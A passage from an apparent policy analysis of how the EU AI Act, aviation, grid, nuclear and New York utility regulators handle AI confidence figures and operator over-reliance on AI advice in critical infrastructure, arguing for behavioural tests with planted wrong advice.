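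Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, and suppliers must state the accuracy figures in the instructions. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy or mention calibration. A supplier could therefore report that 87% of its system's recommendations were correct without reporting how often the recommendations marked with 95% confidence were correct.

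Article 26 also requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Omnibus softened the training duty in Article 4, which applies to AI systems in general. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A course that explains confidence figures could satisfy Article 4 even if some operators still misread the figures afterwards.

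### Would "92% confident" comply?

Suppose a supplier sells a high-risk switching tool that shows "92% confident" beside a plan. Nobody has tested whether its confidence figures match actual results, or whether seeing those figures leads operators to accept more wrong advice.

The missing calibration is hard to defend under Article 13. An operator will naturally read the figure as a 92% chance that the plan will work, and the supplier has no evidence for that. The supplier could honestly state in the manual that the figure is only an internal model score, but operators would still be likely to read it on the screen as a probability, so the supplier would struggle to argue that they can interpret it correctly.

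Article 15 might reveal overconfidence indirectly. If the tool's average stated confidence is 92% and its declared accuracy on the same cases is 87%, its confidence figures are 5 percentage points too high on average. But someone has to compare the two numbers, and even if they match, the tool could still be overconfident in storms. A supplier that shows a conformal range instead can report how often past ranges contained the actual value, which an authority can check.

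The supplier has a better chance of defending its failure to test the system with operators. It could point to a training slide on automation bias, a reject button and a clear manual, and Article 14 does not expressly require proof that these reduce over-reliance. An authority's best reply is Article 9, on risk management, which requires suppliers to assess foreseeable risks and test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. Over-reliance is foreseeable because the Act names it, and measuring it requires tests with people.

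This tool probably fails on calibration but might pass without an operator test. These duties do not yet apply, so no authority has enforced them against an infrastructure tool. Suppliers of high-risk infrastructure tools under Annex III assess their own compliance, so an outside inspector may not see the 92% figure until the tool is in use.

A company that builds its own control-room assistant on a bought-in language model may legally become the assistant's supplier. The Omnibus provides for a written agreement between the supplier of a high-risk system and the companies whose models or components it uses. The agreement must specify the information and technical access needed to comply. A grid company could use it to demand calibration results and notice of model updates. If a company instead turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original supplier must share known limitations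 and failure modes, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be used this way.

### Guidance for aviation, grids, nuclear plants and industrial control

In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its non-binding concept paper on machine learning. In it, EASA asks for systems that can indicate how reliable their output is, based on measurements such as sensor monitoring or on a calculation of uncertainty. It also asks designers to work out which explanations users need and when. EASA followed the paper in November 2025 with a formal proposal for specifications on trustworthy AI. The Omnibus requires future aviation rules to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account.

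North American grid companies must follow reliability standards, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) administers and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission enforces (Mondaq, *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector*, 2026). One of these standards, TOP-010-1(i), took effect in 2018, before the current wave of AI tools. It requires transmission operators to have a procedure for judging and indicating the quality of the data and analysis behind their real-time assessments of the grid. If a company used an AI forecast in those assessments, this requirement could extend to the forecast. However, a warning that the input data are out of date might be enough to comply, and it would give operators much less information than a calibrated probability.

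Mondaq also raises the unsettled question of whether a company faces the same penalties for a breach caused by an AI-driven decision as for one caused by a person. Under NERC's penalty guidelines, having a compliance programme is a factor, so a record of calibration checks and operator tests might help a company's case. NERC's cybersecurity standards also require change management for systems with access to critical grid equipment, and a company could retest an AI tool's confidence figures as part of that process.

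Nuclear regulators have more experience of testing people and control rooms together. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use a review guide, NUREG-0711 (last revised in 2012), to check that designers have had operating crews work through realistic scenarios in a simulator and compared their performance with criteria set beforehand. The guide is not a regulation and was not written for AI advice, but adding a few wrong AI recommendations to those scenarios would make them a test of over-reliance. In a 2024 paper, also non-binding, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators link the scrutiny an AI system needs to how autonomous it is and how serious the consequences of its failure would be.

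Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published voluntary joint principles in December 2025 for AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies warn that staff who depend on AI may lose manual skills, and they advise companies to keep people involved in decisions and plan for AI failures. For a grid company, this advice supports having staff keep practicing without AI as well as running tests with it.

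### New York's inquiry into utilities

According to Mondaq, no US state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations as of August 2026, and only Arizona had opened an examination. New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry on 17 September. Walton (2026) calls it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, but the commission's order does not report any results.

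The order requires electricity, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of every AI system in their operations within 60 days, or by mid-November. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. The order defines AI to include systems that make predictions or recommendations, so it covers decision support tools. The order lists hallucinations, misconfiguration and "functional brittleness" among the risks to safe and reliable service.

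A utility can depend heavily on an accurate AI forecast without its operators over-relying on it, if they catch most of the errors. Operators at another utility could over-rely on a poor tool they use only once a week, by accepting everything it recommends. An inventory will show where the tools are, but the commission would need results from operators to detect over-reliance.

WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that New York utilities must report twice a year, and that the state's commission will use the reports to decide what regulation is needed. Connecticut may open a similar review. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general and consumer counsel have petitioned for details of each system, including its level of human oversight. A utility could formally satisfy the request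 about oversight by stating that an operator approves every action, even if the operator has never rejected one.

### Open formats or compulsory tests

Regulators have good reasons not to prescribe how a tool shows confidence. Different decisions need different displays, and few studies have tested formats on working operators. Requiring a confidence percentage on every recommendation would also force suppliers to show one even when their tool's confidence is no higher for right advice than for wrong advice. Poelitz and colleagues found that hedges based on uninformative confidence did not improve decisions.

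If the law leaves the format open and requires only that users be made aware of over-reliance, a supplier can comply with a warning that doesn't change users' behaviour. A compulsory behavioural test would measure over-reliance directly and let designers choose any display that passes. The rule would have to require that the test include wrong advice; otherwise, a supplier could present a high usability score, like that of GridOptions, as proof of effective oversight.

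The main objections to requiring operator tests of confidence signals are cost and sample size. Every major update could require another test, and few control rooms have enough operators to measure how often they miss rare errors. A universal pass mark would therefore be premature. A regulator could instead require suppliers to report how often operators accepted correct and incorrect advice, with and without the confidence signal, and how many decisions each figure is based on.

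Placing this duty on the supplier would also make it easier to find enough operators to test. Ten customers with 30 operators each could provide 300 people, just enough to rule out an acceptance rate of 1% or more if none of them accepts the planted error. The companies would have to use the same display and similar cases, and differences between their control rooms would make the result less certain than the formula implies.
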